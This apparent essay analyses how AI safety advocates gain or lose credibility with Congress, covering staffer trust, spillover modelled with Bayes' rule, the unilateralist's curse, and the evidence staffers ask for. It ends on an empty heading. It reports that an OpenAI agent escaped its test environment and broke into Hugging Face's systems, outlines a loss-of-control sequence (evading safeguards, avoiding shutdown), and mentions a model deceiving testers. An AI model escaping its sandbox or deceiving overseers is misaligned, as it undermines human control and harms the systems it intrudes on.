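# How inexperienced advocates can damage the credibility of AI risk concerns with policymakers

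## Who speaks to policymakers about AI risk, and why trust matters

AI safety advocates press governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some work for nonprofits, some work for the companies that build the most capable models, and some volunteer in their spare time. Legislators and officials can seldom assess these risks for themselves, so advocates depend heavily on credibility, meaning policymakers' readiness to believe their claims without checking each one.

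People in the field disagree about how to protect their credibility with policymakers. In a spring 2026 Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht counts expert credibility among the movement's strongest assets and worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin it. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Congress will legislate on AI regardless of who takes part, and that the bill will omit the movement's concerns if the movement stays out of politics.

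### Terms and dates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. For AI, the usual worry is superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at almost every mental task and that nobody can reliably control. Many AI safety advocates lead with narrower requests, such as security tests or a duty to report incidents, and give narrower reasons for them.

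Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Many adherents came to believe that AI might destroy humanity, and a good number went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. EA and AI safety are different. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and very few of them can be effective altruists. But the two communities share donors, conferences and staff, and outsiders find them hard to tell apart.

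Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest EA-aligned funder. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has funded AI safety since 2015 and has helped the couple give over $4 billion in total, for causes that also include malaria vaccines, lead poisoning and farm animals.

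The main events, in order:

- November 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, goes bankrupt.
- March to May 2023: thousands of people sign an open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and hundreds of scientists and executives sign a statement on extinction risk.
- Late 2023: Politico reports that money from Open Philanthropy helps to pay for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies.
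- January 2025: Donald Trump returns to the White House and revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI.
- September 2026: the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issue public warnings, Trump rejects an international slowdown, and his officials turn on effective altruism.

### The advocates

The nonprofits use quite different methods. ControlAI, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, tries to meet many lawmakers. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports meetings with 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These are the group's own figures, and the number of meetings doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence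 for longer than almost anyone, treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at its offices.

AI companies have their own policy teams. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Besides money, the companies also have an advantage in knowing things about unreleased models that outsiders can't. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a House committee's staff separate classified briefings on models that can find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A company employee in such a meeting may sincerely advocate for AI safety, but the employer still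 has a large stake in what the committee does next.

Researchers gain access to policymakers through their expertise. Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Some technical experts work inside Congress. Wagstaff (2025), a machine-learning scientist who had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes doing so in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*. Fellows, whom outside organisations fund to work in a public office or think tank for a fixed term, are harder to classify because they may be working for the policymaker.

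Volunteers make up the rest. Torres (2026) offers other volunteers a printable kit for meeting legislators, including a one-page card with a plan for a 30-minute meeting, "common pushbacks" with replies, and advice drawn from more than 140 briefings. Near the top, the kit's handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, quotes the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A careful person could use the kit well, but someone could also take the card into a congressional office with very little other preparation.

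### The policymakers

Advocates rarely meet a member of Congress first. They meet policy staff, who brief the member and often write the bill. Each member's personal office has a chief of staff, a legislative director and legislative assistants who divide the subjects between them. Committees employ separate staff, who research and draft within the committee's jurisdiction and tend to know it far better than personal staff do. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) reports that more than 17,000 people work for elected leaders in Congress, and that only a small part of them advise on policy.

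Some House members now seek advice themselves. In November 2026, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The founders pointed to a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the caucus plans to build relationships with outside experts.

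Agency officials turn laws and executive orders into working rules and can often act when Congress does not. The European Commission proposes EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the national governments amend and adopt. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. An advocate in Brussels needs to persuade the officials who write guidance and judge compliance, as well as the politicians who vote.

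### Why a busy staffer relies on the source

Legislative assistants cover AI alongside several other subjects. According to LegBranch's *Congressional Brain Drain*, a summary of staff surveys from 2017 and 2019, the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day, and more than 65% of staff work at least 50 hours a week. Average tenure is 3.1 years. The surveys are old, but the pressure doesn't seem to have eased. Noveck (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress over 81 million communications a year, which is roughly 150,000 per voting member, while committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. ControlAI's 195,000 messages would make up about 0.25% of one year's total.

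Suppose an advocate tells a legislator's assistant that an AI model deceived the people testing it. To check, she would have to find the technical report, understand the set-up, learn whether the researchers had pushed the model towards deception, and ask someone independent whether the result held up. Checking that one claim could take a day. Judging the speaker is much faster. She can ask whether the last thing this person told her was right, whether a colleague will vouch for them, and who pays them. If she passes the claim to her boss, who repeats it at a hearing, her own reputation depends on whether it is true.

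Congress once had an in-house body, the Office of Technology Assessment, that could do some of the checking. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s, and the successor team at the Government Accountability Office does not fully replace it. In a Congressional Management Foundation survey cited in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, 81% of senior aides said access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it. They were even less satisfied with the time available.

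In 2022 Kirshenbaum asked 26 current and former senior staffers, from 15 Democratic and 11 Republican offices, where they would look for information on three scientific subjects: the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, genetically modified organisms, and climate change. She ranked the sources by how often and how favourably the staffers mentioned them. Party leadership came first and committee staff second. Industry lobbyists came seventh, academic scientists eighth, think tanks ninth and non-governmental organisations last. Trust and relationships came up in 25 of the 26 conversations. One veteran Democratic aide valued good industry lobbyists because they "will tell you straight" what the client thinks and what deal the client could accept. Staffers saw nonprofits as delivering a message influenced by their boards and fundraising.

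Another Democratic aide described whole days of visitors announcing a crisis, estimated that they were not telling the truth 95% of the time, and saw the job as finding the other 5%. AI safety advocates come to such an office warning of a larger crisis than anyone else, and they usually belong to one of the bottom three categories on Kirshenbaum's list.

Kirshenbaum's sample was small and recruited largely through her own contacts, and she did not ask about AI. But if she is even roughly right, nonprofits and academics start from a low level of trust before any AI safety advocate has made a mistake. Some of the cold reception blamed on inexperienced advocates may therefore reflect that low starting trust.

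Trust in a source is also a poor guide to whether the source is right. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed senior staffers and found that they misjudged what their own constituents wanted. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged it more. So policymakers can overlook an advocate who is right because someone else reached them earlier and kept in contact longer. Their trust may be less settled on AI than on older subjects. After a Washington conference in November 2026, ethanelasky (2026) wrote in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that many legislators and staffers want to learn about AI and "don't know who to trust".

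All of this evidence comes from Congress. Commission officials are mostly career civil servants who cover narrower policy areas, so they may check more claims themselves and rely less on who is making them.

### Three causes of lost credibility

An advocate can lose credibility by making a mistake that a policymaker can check. In a hypothetical case, a researcher writes in a memo to a Senate aide that a bill will become law next month because the House has just passed it. The aide knows that the Senate has not scheduled a vote. She cannot check his claims about AI models, but she recognizes this mistake and reads the rest of the memo with less patience.

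Policymakers can also lose trust in someone because of another person's conduct. For example, an analyst might publish accurate papers and make their funding public. If a volunteer from a different group shouts at a receptionist, the office might still cancel the analyst's meeting the next day because both groups have "AI safety" in their names.

There are also attacks from opponents who would object to any advocate. In a final hypothetical case, a trade association that wants no AI rules sends every committee office a flyer calling the same analyst a paid prophet of doom. Neither she nor anyone connected with her has made a mistake, and the association would have targeted another advocate if she had not been involved.

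These problems need different remedies. Training can prevent errors, and it may reduce harm by association if it reaches the volunteer as well as the analyst, but it will not stop the flyer. Real cases tend to mix the causes, because a competent opponent prefers to attack with a true story. The Center for AI Safety hired the video producer John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. His error also reflected on colleagues who had never heard the podcast, and anyone hostile to AI regulation can go on quoting it.

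The Trump administration's official campaign of September 2026 is closer to a pure attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Nolan and Forlini read the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Even so, the movement's association with the left helped make it a target, since about 70% of its members lean left, according to its own 2024 survey.

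Inexperience is mostly relevant to the advocate's own errors. An inexperienced advocate doesn't know how policy work is done, including who drafts, who decides, and what a staffer can use and when. This has little to do with age or eminence. A Nobel laureate can be inexperienced in this sense, and so can a chief executive who has never had to learn that one committee authorises a programme and another funds it. One of Kirshenbaum's interviewees complained of people with great technical expertise and "no idea what it's like to be a staffer". Kirshenbaum herself arrived in a Senate office with master's degrees in science and in policy, and found that neither had prepared her for the job. A 26-year-old with three years as a legislative assistant would count as experienced, and as highly experienced by the standards of Capitol Hill, where most people in charge of a policy portfolio have worked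 for only a year or two.

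## How one advocate's mistake affects trust in others

A staffer who catches one AI safety advocate in an error may trust the next advocate a little less. This change in trust towards people who did not make the error is called spillover. Between 2018 and 2020, several effective altruists warned that a small, new field like theirs was especially vulnerable to it.

### The warnings of 2018 to 2020

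*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel, was first published in October 2018 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The article describes "fragile" fields, in which well-meaning people can easily do harm. A field can be fragile because it has no settled reputation, because no one can tell whether its projects are working, because its experts disagree and outsiders therefore judge it by the people in it, or because its opponents can use one person's mistake against everyone. AI policy has all of these features, and the article calls it possibly the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends. Global health is safer because it is large, people accept it as legitimate, and success is often measurable. When 80,000 Hours announced the article, it added that the first people in a neglected field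 have a "disproportionate influence on the field's reputation".

In one of Wiblin and Lempel's examples, a founder pitches a new idea to every likely millionaire before thinking through the objections. The donors say no, and they are also less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. The main worry about inexperienced AI safety advocates is that they will have the same effect on policymakers, such as the staff of a Senate committee. Advocates can lose credibility even when they are right. Wiblin and Lempel also describe Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. After miscommunications and quarrels in his hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and gave up handwashing, and thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right.

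Later that month, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave a similar warning in a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference for effective altruists. They said that even a small project can attract press coverage that outsiders take as representative of the whole community. They named AI policy as an area where it is much easier to do more harm than good.

Hilton (2019), in *Managing risk in the EA policy space*, was less worried. He listed damage to reputations among the risks of pushing policy ideas, along with bad policy and the spread of dangerous information. But he thought it was mainly campaigners and people with access to power who needed to weigh these risks carefully. He told researchers not to be afraid of talking to government departments, as long as they remembered that their ideas "may well be terrible".

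Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) reply that the same reasoning suggests the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than merely useless ones. If so, a type of project can do harm overall even when nearly every instance of it helps. For example, 99 meetings that each did one unit of good would not make up for a single meeting that did 150 units of harm.

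Together, the warnings have four premises: policymakers judge a new field by the members they happen to meet, a bad impression lasts, one mistake can do as much harm as good work can do good, and somebody will probably make such a mistake. The warnings support these premises with examples and theory, but don't include a count of how often such harm occurs.

### How trust in a person becomes trust in a group

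*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, not by declaring his good faith. An adviser with bad motives therefore has a reason to behave well for a time, then use the trust he has earned to deceive when the gain is large enough.

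This helps explain why the senior staffers in Kirshenbaum's interviews ranked industry lobbyists above academics and nonprofits. A lobbyist will need the same office again next month and would lose something by misleading it, while a volunteer who visits Congress once a year has no record there and little to lose. Sobel's theory is about motives, whereas an inexperienced advocate usually means well and gets something wrong. But a staffer who hears a false claim can't easily tell whether it was a mistake or an attempt to mislead her.

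A staffer who doesn't know an advocate can judge him by what she knows about his group. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, defined a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. He argued that it matters only when outsiders see individual records imperfectly. If a staffer knew how all of an advocate's claims had turned out, she wouldn't need his group's record. If individual records were completely hidden, no member would gain by protecting the group's reputation. AI safety advocates are somewhere in between. A committee aide may have heard something about an analyst who asks for a meeting, but she won't have checked his last ten memos.

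### A worked example

Suppose a staffer meets an AI safety advocate for the first time. A reliable advocate has a 5% chance of making a false claim that she can check, and an unreliable one has a 40% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that 90% of advocates are reliable, and a 30% chance that only 50% are. Before he speaks, she therefore gives him a 78% chance of being reliable (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). She would give the same figure for any of his colleagues she has never met.

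He makes one claim, and it is false. An advocate from the better pool would do this 8.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4), and an advocate from the worse pool 22.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4). Weighted by her 70% and 30%, the overall chance of a false claim was 12.7%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives her new beliefs:

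- The speaker is reliable: 0.78 × 0.05 ÷ 0.127 = 31%.
- The advocates come from the better pool: 0.7 × 0.085 ÷ 0.127 = 47%.
- The unmet colleague is reliable: 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 69%.

So the speaker has lost 47 points of trust, and a colleague who wasn't in the room has lost nine.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey of staffers. Other numbers would give a larger or smaller spillover, but any spillover requires two conditions. The first is that the staffer is unsure about the quality of the pool of advocates. The table compares her with staffers who already know it.

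| What the staffer believes about the pool | Trust in the speaker, before and after | Trust in an unmet colleague, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure (70% better, 30% worse) | 78%, then 31% | 78%, then 69% |
| Certain it is the better pool | 90%, then 53% | 90%, then 90% |
| Certain it is the worse pool | 50%, then 11% | 50%, then 50% |

The other condition is that she thinks the speaker and the colleague belong to the same group. If she takes the speaker for a crank with no connection to the colleague's organisation, her trust in the colleague stays at 78%.

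This supports the claim that trust in new fields is more fragile than trust in established ones. A staffer who began 95% sure that she was dealing with the better pool would lower her trust in the colleague only from 88% to 85%. A field with a bad reputation also has less trust to lose. The Democratic aide who told Kirshenbaum that visitors were not telling the truth 95% of the time could hardly have become much less trusting of the next visitor.

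Advocates can try to limit the damage from others' mistakes by keeping their distance from people who might embarrass them. But the staffer decides which advocates to group together, and she may do so based on two words in an organisation's name. Keeping their distance can also mean that advocates gain less trust from others' successes. In their EA Global talk, Dalton and Vollmer pointed out that a successful project improves the reputation of whatever it works on.

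The example gives no reason to think that spillover is harmful on average. One accurate claim would have raised the staffer's trust in the colleague only from 78% to 79%, compared with a fall of nine points for a false one. But she expects accurate claims to be about seven times as common, and by her own estimate the gains and losses cancel out. If the pool really is the better one, her trust in it will tend to rise with every claim she checks.

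A policymaker can tell immediately when an advocate gets the legislative calendar wrong, but verifying a correct claim about how a model behaved in testing could take her a day. If she notices the errors but not the accurate claims, she will gradually lose trust in advocates as a group, even if most of them are reliable. I think this is a good reason for advocates to be cautious.

### How long a bad impression lasts

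The advocate's false claim divided the staffer's odds on the better pool by about 2.65 (0.225 ÷ 0.085). An accurate claim from a new advocate multiplies those odds by about 1.18 (0.915 ÷ 0.775), so it would take about six accurate claims, each from a different new advocate, to bring her back to her original 70%. The man who made the mistake could do it with five accurate claims, which would restore her trust in him and therefore in the pool, but she would have to keep meeting him. If each claim takes a day to check, either route would take her about a working week, and she has no particular reason to spend that time.

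Tirole's model shows how a bad reputation can last much longer. Some people in it are always honest, some never are, and the rest are opportunists, who stay honest when a good reputation benefits them. A one-off temptation corrupts everyone present. In the next period, the temptation is gone and newcomers arrive with clean records. Employers can't tell them from older workers whose misconduct was never discovered, so they distrust both. An opportunist who faces years of distrust anyway gains little by staying honest, so he acts dishonestly too, which gives employers reason to distrust the next newcomers. A short crackdown has no lasting effect, because suspicion takes a minimum number of periods to fade. In the version published in 1996, Tirole called this an "original sin", for which newcomers can go on suffering after the guilty generation has left.

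Exaggeration would be the counterpart of corruption in advocacy. If staffers discount whatever AI safety advocates tell them, a careful advocate will sound as though there is hardly a problem, and a less scrupulous one will exaggerate to compensate.

This may not carry over well to Congress. Tirole assumed that the chance of discovering old misconduct never declines, and he suggested that other researchers add forgetting to the model. Forgetting matters a great deal on Capitol Hill because the average staffer stays for about three years. An aide who sat through a terrible meeting in 2023 may well have left by 2026.

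Published mistakes last longer than private ones. In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It wasn't sure this was the best advice, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still believe it is the group's top recommendation, even though the group has said several times that it isn't, partly because journalists draw on earlier articles.

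### How much harm one advocate can do

By 2022 some effective altruists thought the caution had gone too far. Hilton (2022), in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, complained that the fund hardly ever paid for new projects to influence policy. Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed that she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research. She could think of three such grants in the past year. One of her reasons was that a badly run policy project affects the others, so she consulted people who worked in policy before deciding. She worried, among other things, that a poor project would make policymakers think people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent.

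One commenter replied that incompetent advocates rarely get far enough to do damage, because so many lobbyists, officials and think tanks influence legislation that bad ideas usually fail. The commenter added that policymakers already hear from so many groups that they will hardly notice one more. Bergal answered that people who want a policymaker's attention often get it, and that the policymaker forms an impression of them whether or not their proposal succeeds.

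Bergal seems to be right about the impression. In the worked example, one claim to one listener is enough to do damage, even if it doesn't affect any bill. But the commenter has a point about scale. Congress has 535 voting members, and a bad meeting somewhat reduces one office's trust in the field. It does wider damage only if other people hear about it or that office is unusually important.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks a good safety researcher could do more harm than good simply by irritating one important person at a bad moment. Karnofsky says he has heard lots of such stories, but it is hard to tell from them how large the risk is without knowing how many meetings went well.

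Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that someone who takes on an important project may displace a more competent person who would have succeeded, in which case the harm is as large as the good that success would have done. They don't establish how likely this is. Bergal had seen something similar in other EA projects, where newcomers held back because a space looked taken or because they felt obliged to work with whoever was there first.

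Dalton and Vollmer expected harm for a different reason. Effective altruism was doing unusually well in 2018, and they argued that a random disturbance is more likely to harm than help anything doing unusually well. Their argument is much weaker now, because since the FTX collapse and the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruists, few people would call the movement's standing in Washington unusually good.

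Experience may not always lower the risk. Hilton reported that people in policy thought senior figures brought political baggage, while junior ones could escape notice. He also thought that refusing money could make a project more dangerous, for example if it then couldn't hire a good communications person.

### Why somebody usually takes the harmful step

Suppose a friendly Senate aide shares a draft bill in confidence with 20 AI safety groups. Leaking it would be a mistake, because the aide would never again share a draft with any of them. Each group decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would help. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance that at least one group leaks the draft is therefore about 88%, even though every group means well.

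*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. With p at 10%, at least one of five groups would leak the draft 41% of the time, and at least one of 50 groups would leak it more than 99% of the time. A growing field will therefore make more blunders of this kind even if its members are as careful as before.

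Warnings may not help much. 80,000 Hours expected that cautious people, who need its advice least, would be the most likely to heed it. If the ten most cautious of twenty groups withdrew from policy work, the other ten would still have at least a 65% chance of producing a leak, and the field would have lost its most careful advocates.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation share their reasoning, consider that they may be the most optimistic member of the group, or let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. A friend's approval is a weaker safeguard. If each of the 20 groups had to convince one outside reviewer with the same 10% error rate, the chance of a leak would drop from 88% to 18%. If a group could instead ask the other 19 until one agreed, the chance would be 61%.

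All these figures assume that the groups err independently. Real AI safety groups share funders, conferences and staff, so their errors probably overlap. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a leak would be only 10%. The curse also applies only to steps that one group can take alone and that affect everybody. A leak or a press stunt can meet both conditions, but most meetings with staffers don't.

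Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to deferring to others. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had deferred to them, the papers might have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They also concede that where people are already too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

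The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block a good project. If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and each has a veto, they will stop 41% of good projects. Hilton had heard that the Long-Term Future Fund turned down some applicants because of an anonymous veto. A fund manager replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, although an expert's negative opinion would probably be decisive on policy projects. Two experts with the same error rate and veto power would stop 19% of good projects. Five would stop 8% if at least two had to object.

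## What evidence legislative staff ask for

Staffers who trust an advocate still have to decide what to do with the claim. In 1980, Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas, who studied mental health officials, found that decision-makers apply a truth test and a utility test to research. *Predicting research use in a public health policy environment* explains that officials apply the truth test by asking whether the research is sound and whether it fits their own experience, and the utility test by asking whether it points to something they could do and whether it challenges current policy.

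When research contradicted these officials' experience, they cared most about whether it was sound, but they still cared when it confirmed what they already thought. They also valued research that challenged existing policy, even if they couldn't use it immediately.

This makes it hard to warn about something that has never happened. A thin survey can be enough to convince a Senate aide that new paperwork will hurt small firms, because she has heard small firms complain before. But she has no similar experience to draw on when an advocate tells her that an AI model could permanently escape human control, so she has to judge the claim by the quality of the research, which is what she is least able to check.

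### How congressional staff use research

Staffers often want research for a different purpose than researchers intended. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "substantive" use, which helps an office choose a policy, from "strategic" use, which helps it defend one it has already chosen. Between 2017 and 2019, the team interviewed 16 staffers who covered energy, natural resources and science, then held structured interviews with 42 more House and Senate staffers, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*. About 70% of the use was strategic, according to Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024), which reports on a talk by Akerlof.

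Science and engineering fellows in congressional offices had almost exactly the same ratio. They had less trouble finding and understanding research, but they still used it mainly to support settled positions. Akerlof and colleagues attribute this to the structure and culture of Congress. If they are right, explaining a paper more clearly won't do much to change the position of an office that has already made up its mind.

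Undecided offices are more promising but harder to help. Their staffers reported more trouble with lack of time, finding and understanding the information, and knowing whom to call. A member of the research team wrote in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that the best openings are in new scientific issues that the parties haven't yet fought over.

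In *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 article based on 30 interviews, Kirshenbaum reports that senior staffers were frank about using research strategically. One Democratic aide described looking for "science and information and experts that would support" the party's position. A Republican aide said the office asked what could win members' votes before it asked what the research showed. None of the interviewees would call a scientist first. Staffers with less than three years in the job tended to start with the Congressional Research Service, government agencies or Google, while the longest-serving ones asked colleagues, committee staff and industry lobbyists.

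According to Fancy Comma, both fellows and regular staff checked a source's credibility by looking at its bias, its expertise and the quality of its publications. One interviewee in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of state health policy, said, "Just saying you’re non-partisan doesn’t make you non-partisan". A research staffer in the same study, who had no scientific background, said the office didn't use research it couldn't digest, "so lobbyists are really helpful".

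The same paper may also get a different reception from each party. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the scientific references in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made an average of 196 more citations to science in the next two-year Congress.

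The parties also cited different papers. Of the papers cited at least twice in committee documents, 31% were cited by both parties. The expected share was 59% if party had made no difference. The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, so different agendas don't fully explain it. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage. They cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

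Trust in scientists may be part of the reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals. Among Democrats, 96% had at least partial trust in scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44% had complete trust. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 10%. Opening with "leading scientists agree" therefore works better in Democratic offices, though most Republicans in the survey also had some trust in scientists. Scientists may be widening the gap. Staffers from both parties complained to Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly visit Democrats.

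Citations are limited evidence because they show what a committee chose to display, not what changed anyone's mind. The data also end in 2021, before most offices had thought much about AI. Still, among papers that only one party's committees cited, fewer than 2% were preprints, which are papers that haven't passed peer review. That is awkward for AI safety advocates, because much AI safety research circulates as preprints. Other sciences rely more on journals, which partly explains the low figure, but a committee aide who is used to journal articles may still wonder why the advocate doesn't have one.

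Papers that both parties cite are rare, making up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 cited papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. Furnas and Wang (2026) found in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* that these papers are also disproportionately influential.

### Questions about a model that escapes control

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he told Politico that being scared wasn't enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what threat or harm Congress was trying to stop.

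Suppose an advocate tells a House member's legislative assistant that a future model could escape human control. He wants her boss to support a bill that would require developers of the largest models to report any case in which a model breaks out of the limits its operators set, and to let independent testers examine new models before release. She will probably want to know what the harm is, how it would come about, who says so, who disagrees, what the bill would change, what it would cost, and who in the district cares. Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions.

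| Kind of evidence | What it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | How the harm could come about | Whether something much worse would follow |
| Evaluations (controlled tests of a model) | Which steps a model can already carry out | Whether it would do the same outside the test |
| Expert surveys | Who says so, and who disagrees | Whether experts can predict this kind of event |
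| Forecasts | How likely the harm is, and how soon | Whether the forecaster's past record carries over |
| Analogies | What the harm would look like, and what a law could change | Whether AI resembles the earlier case |

"Loss of control" describes a situation without specifying who gets hurt, which the legislative assistant needs to know. The advocate might compare the model to a computer worm that spreads through hospital networks after its author can no longer recall it. The assistant can picture that, but she can also reply with an analogy of her own, such as a feared computer failure that never happened.

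An advocate can explain how an AI model might cause serious damage by dividing the claim into steps. The model would have to pursue something its operators don't want, get past their safeguards, keep running where nobody can shut it down, and then do the damage. Suppose a staffer gives the first step a 50% chance and the later steps 40%, 20% and 25%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The whole sequence then has a 1% chance. The OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment in July 2026 is evidence about the safeguards. If it raises her estimate for that step from 40% to 80%, the total rises to 2%. The escape is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have shut the agent down, and she may point this out if the advocate presents it as proof of the whole sequence.

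A survey can show a staffer that concern about AI risk extends beyond one organisation or one donor's grantees. Forecasts are more useful if the forecaster has a record the staffer can check, such as correct predictions last year of what models would do this year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of the information about AI systems remains proprietary, so the best-informed witnesses often work for the developers. If an advocate's strongest evidence comes from a company, the staffer will want to know what the company gains from the bill.

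An advocate should be able to name a serious critic and state the critic's case fairly. Otherwise the staffer will hear it later from someone else and wonder why the advocate left it out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers adopt duties of transparency, adversarial testing and regular audits of their own uncertainty. These would give outsiders something to check besides the researcher's confidence.

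The paper also discusses the writer Alex Flint's short 2021 argument for taking AI risk seriously. Flint argued that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power are dangerous, that uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the danger, and that precautions are therefore prudent. The assistant could accept every step and still not know whether to support this bill. To show what the bill would change, the advocate needs evidence about reporting rules and outside testing, not research on how dangerous AI is. That evidence could come from aviation, where regulators have long learned from near misses.

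Legislative staff also ask about cost. If a trade association brings an estimate and the advocate doesn't, the association's figure may be the only one in the briefing memo. An advocate could prepare by asking a small developer how many hours a report would take.

A bill's effect on the district can determine whether the member spends any time on it. All the offices in Kirshenbaum's sample valued constituents' views highly, and they were most likely to consult academics at universities in their own state. A local hospital administrator who has dealt with a cyberattack, or a computer scientist from the state university, may therefore be more useful in the meeting than a more famous researcher from elsewhere.

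### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

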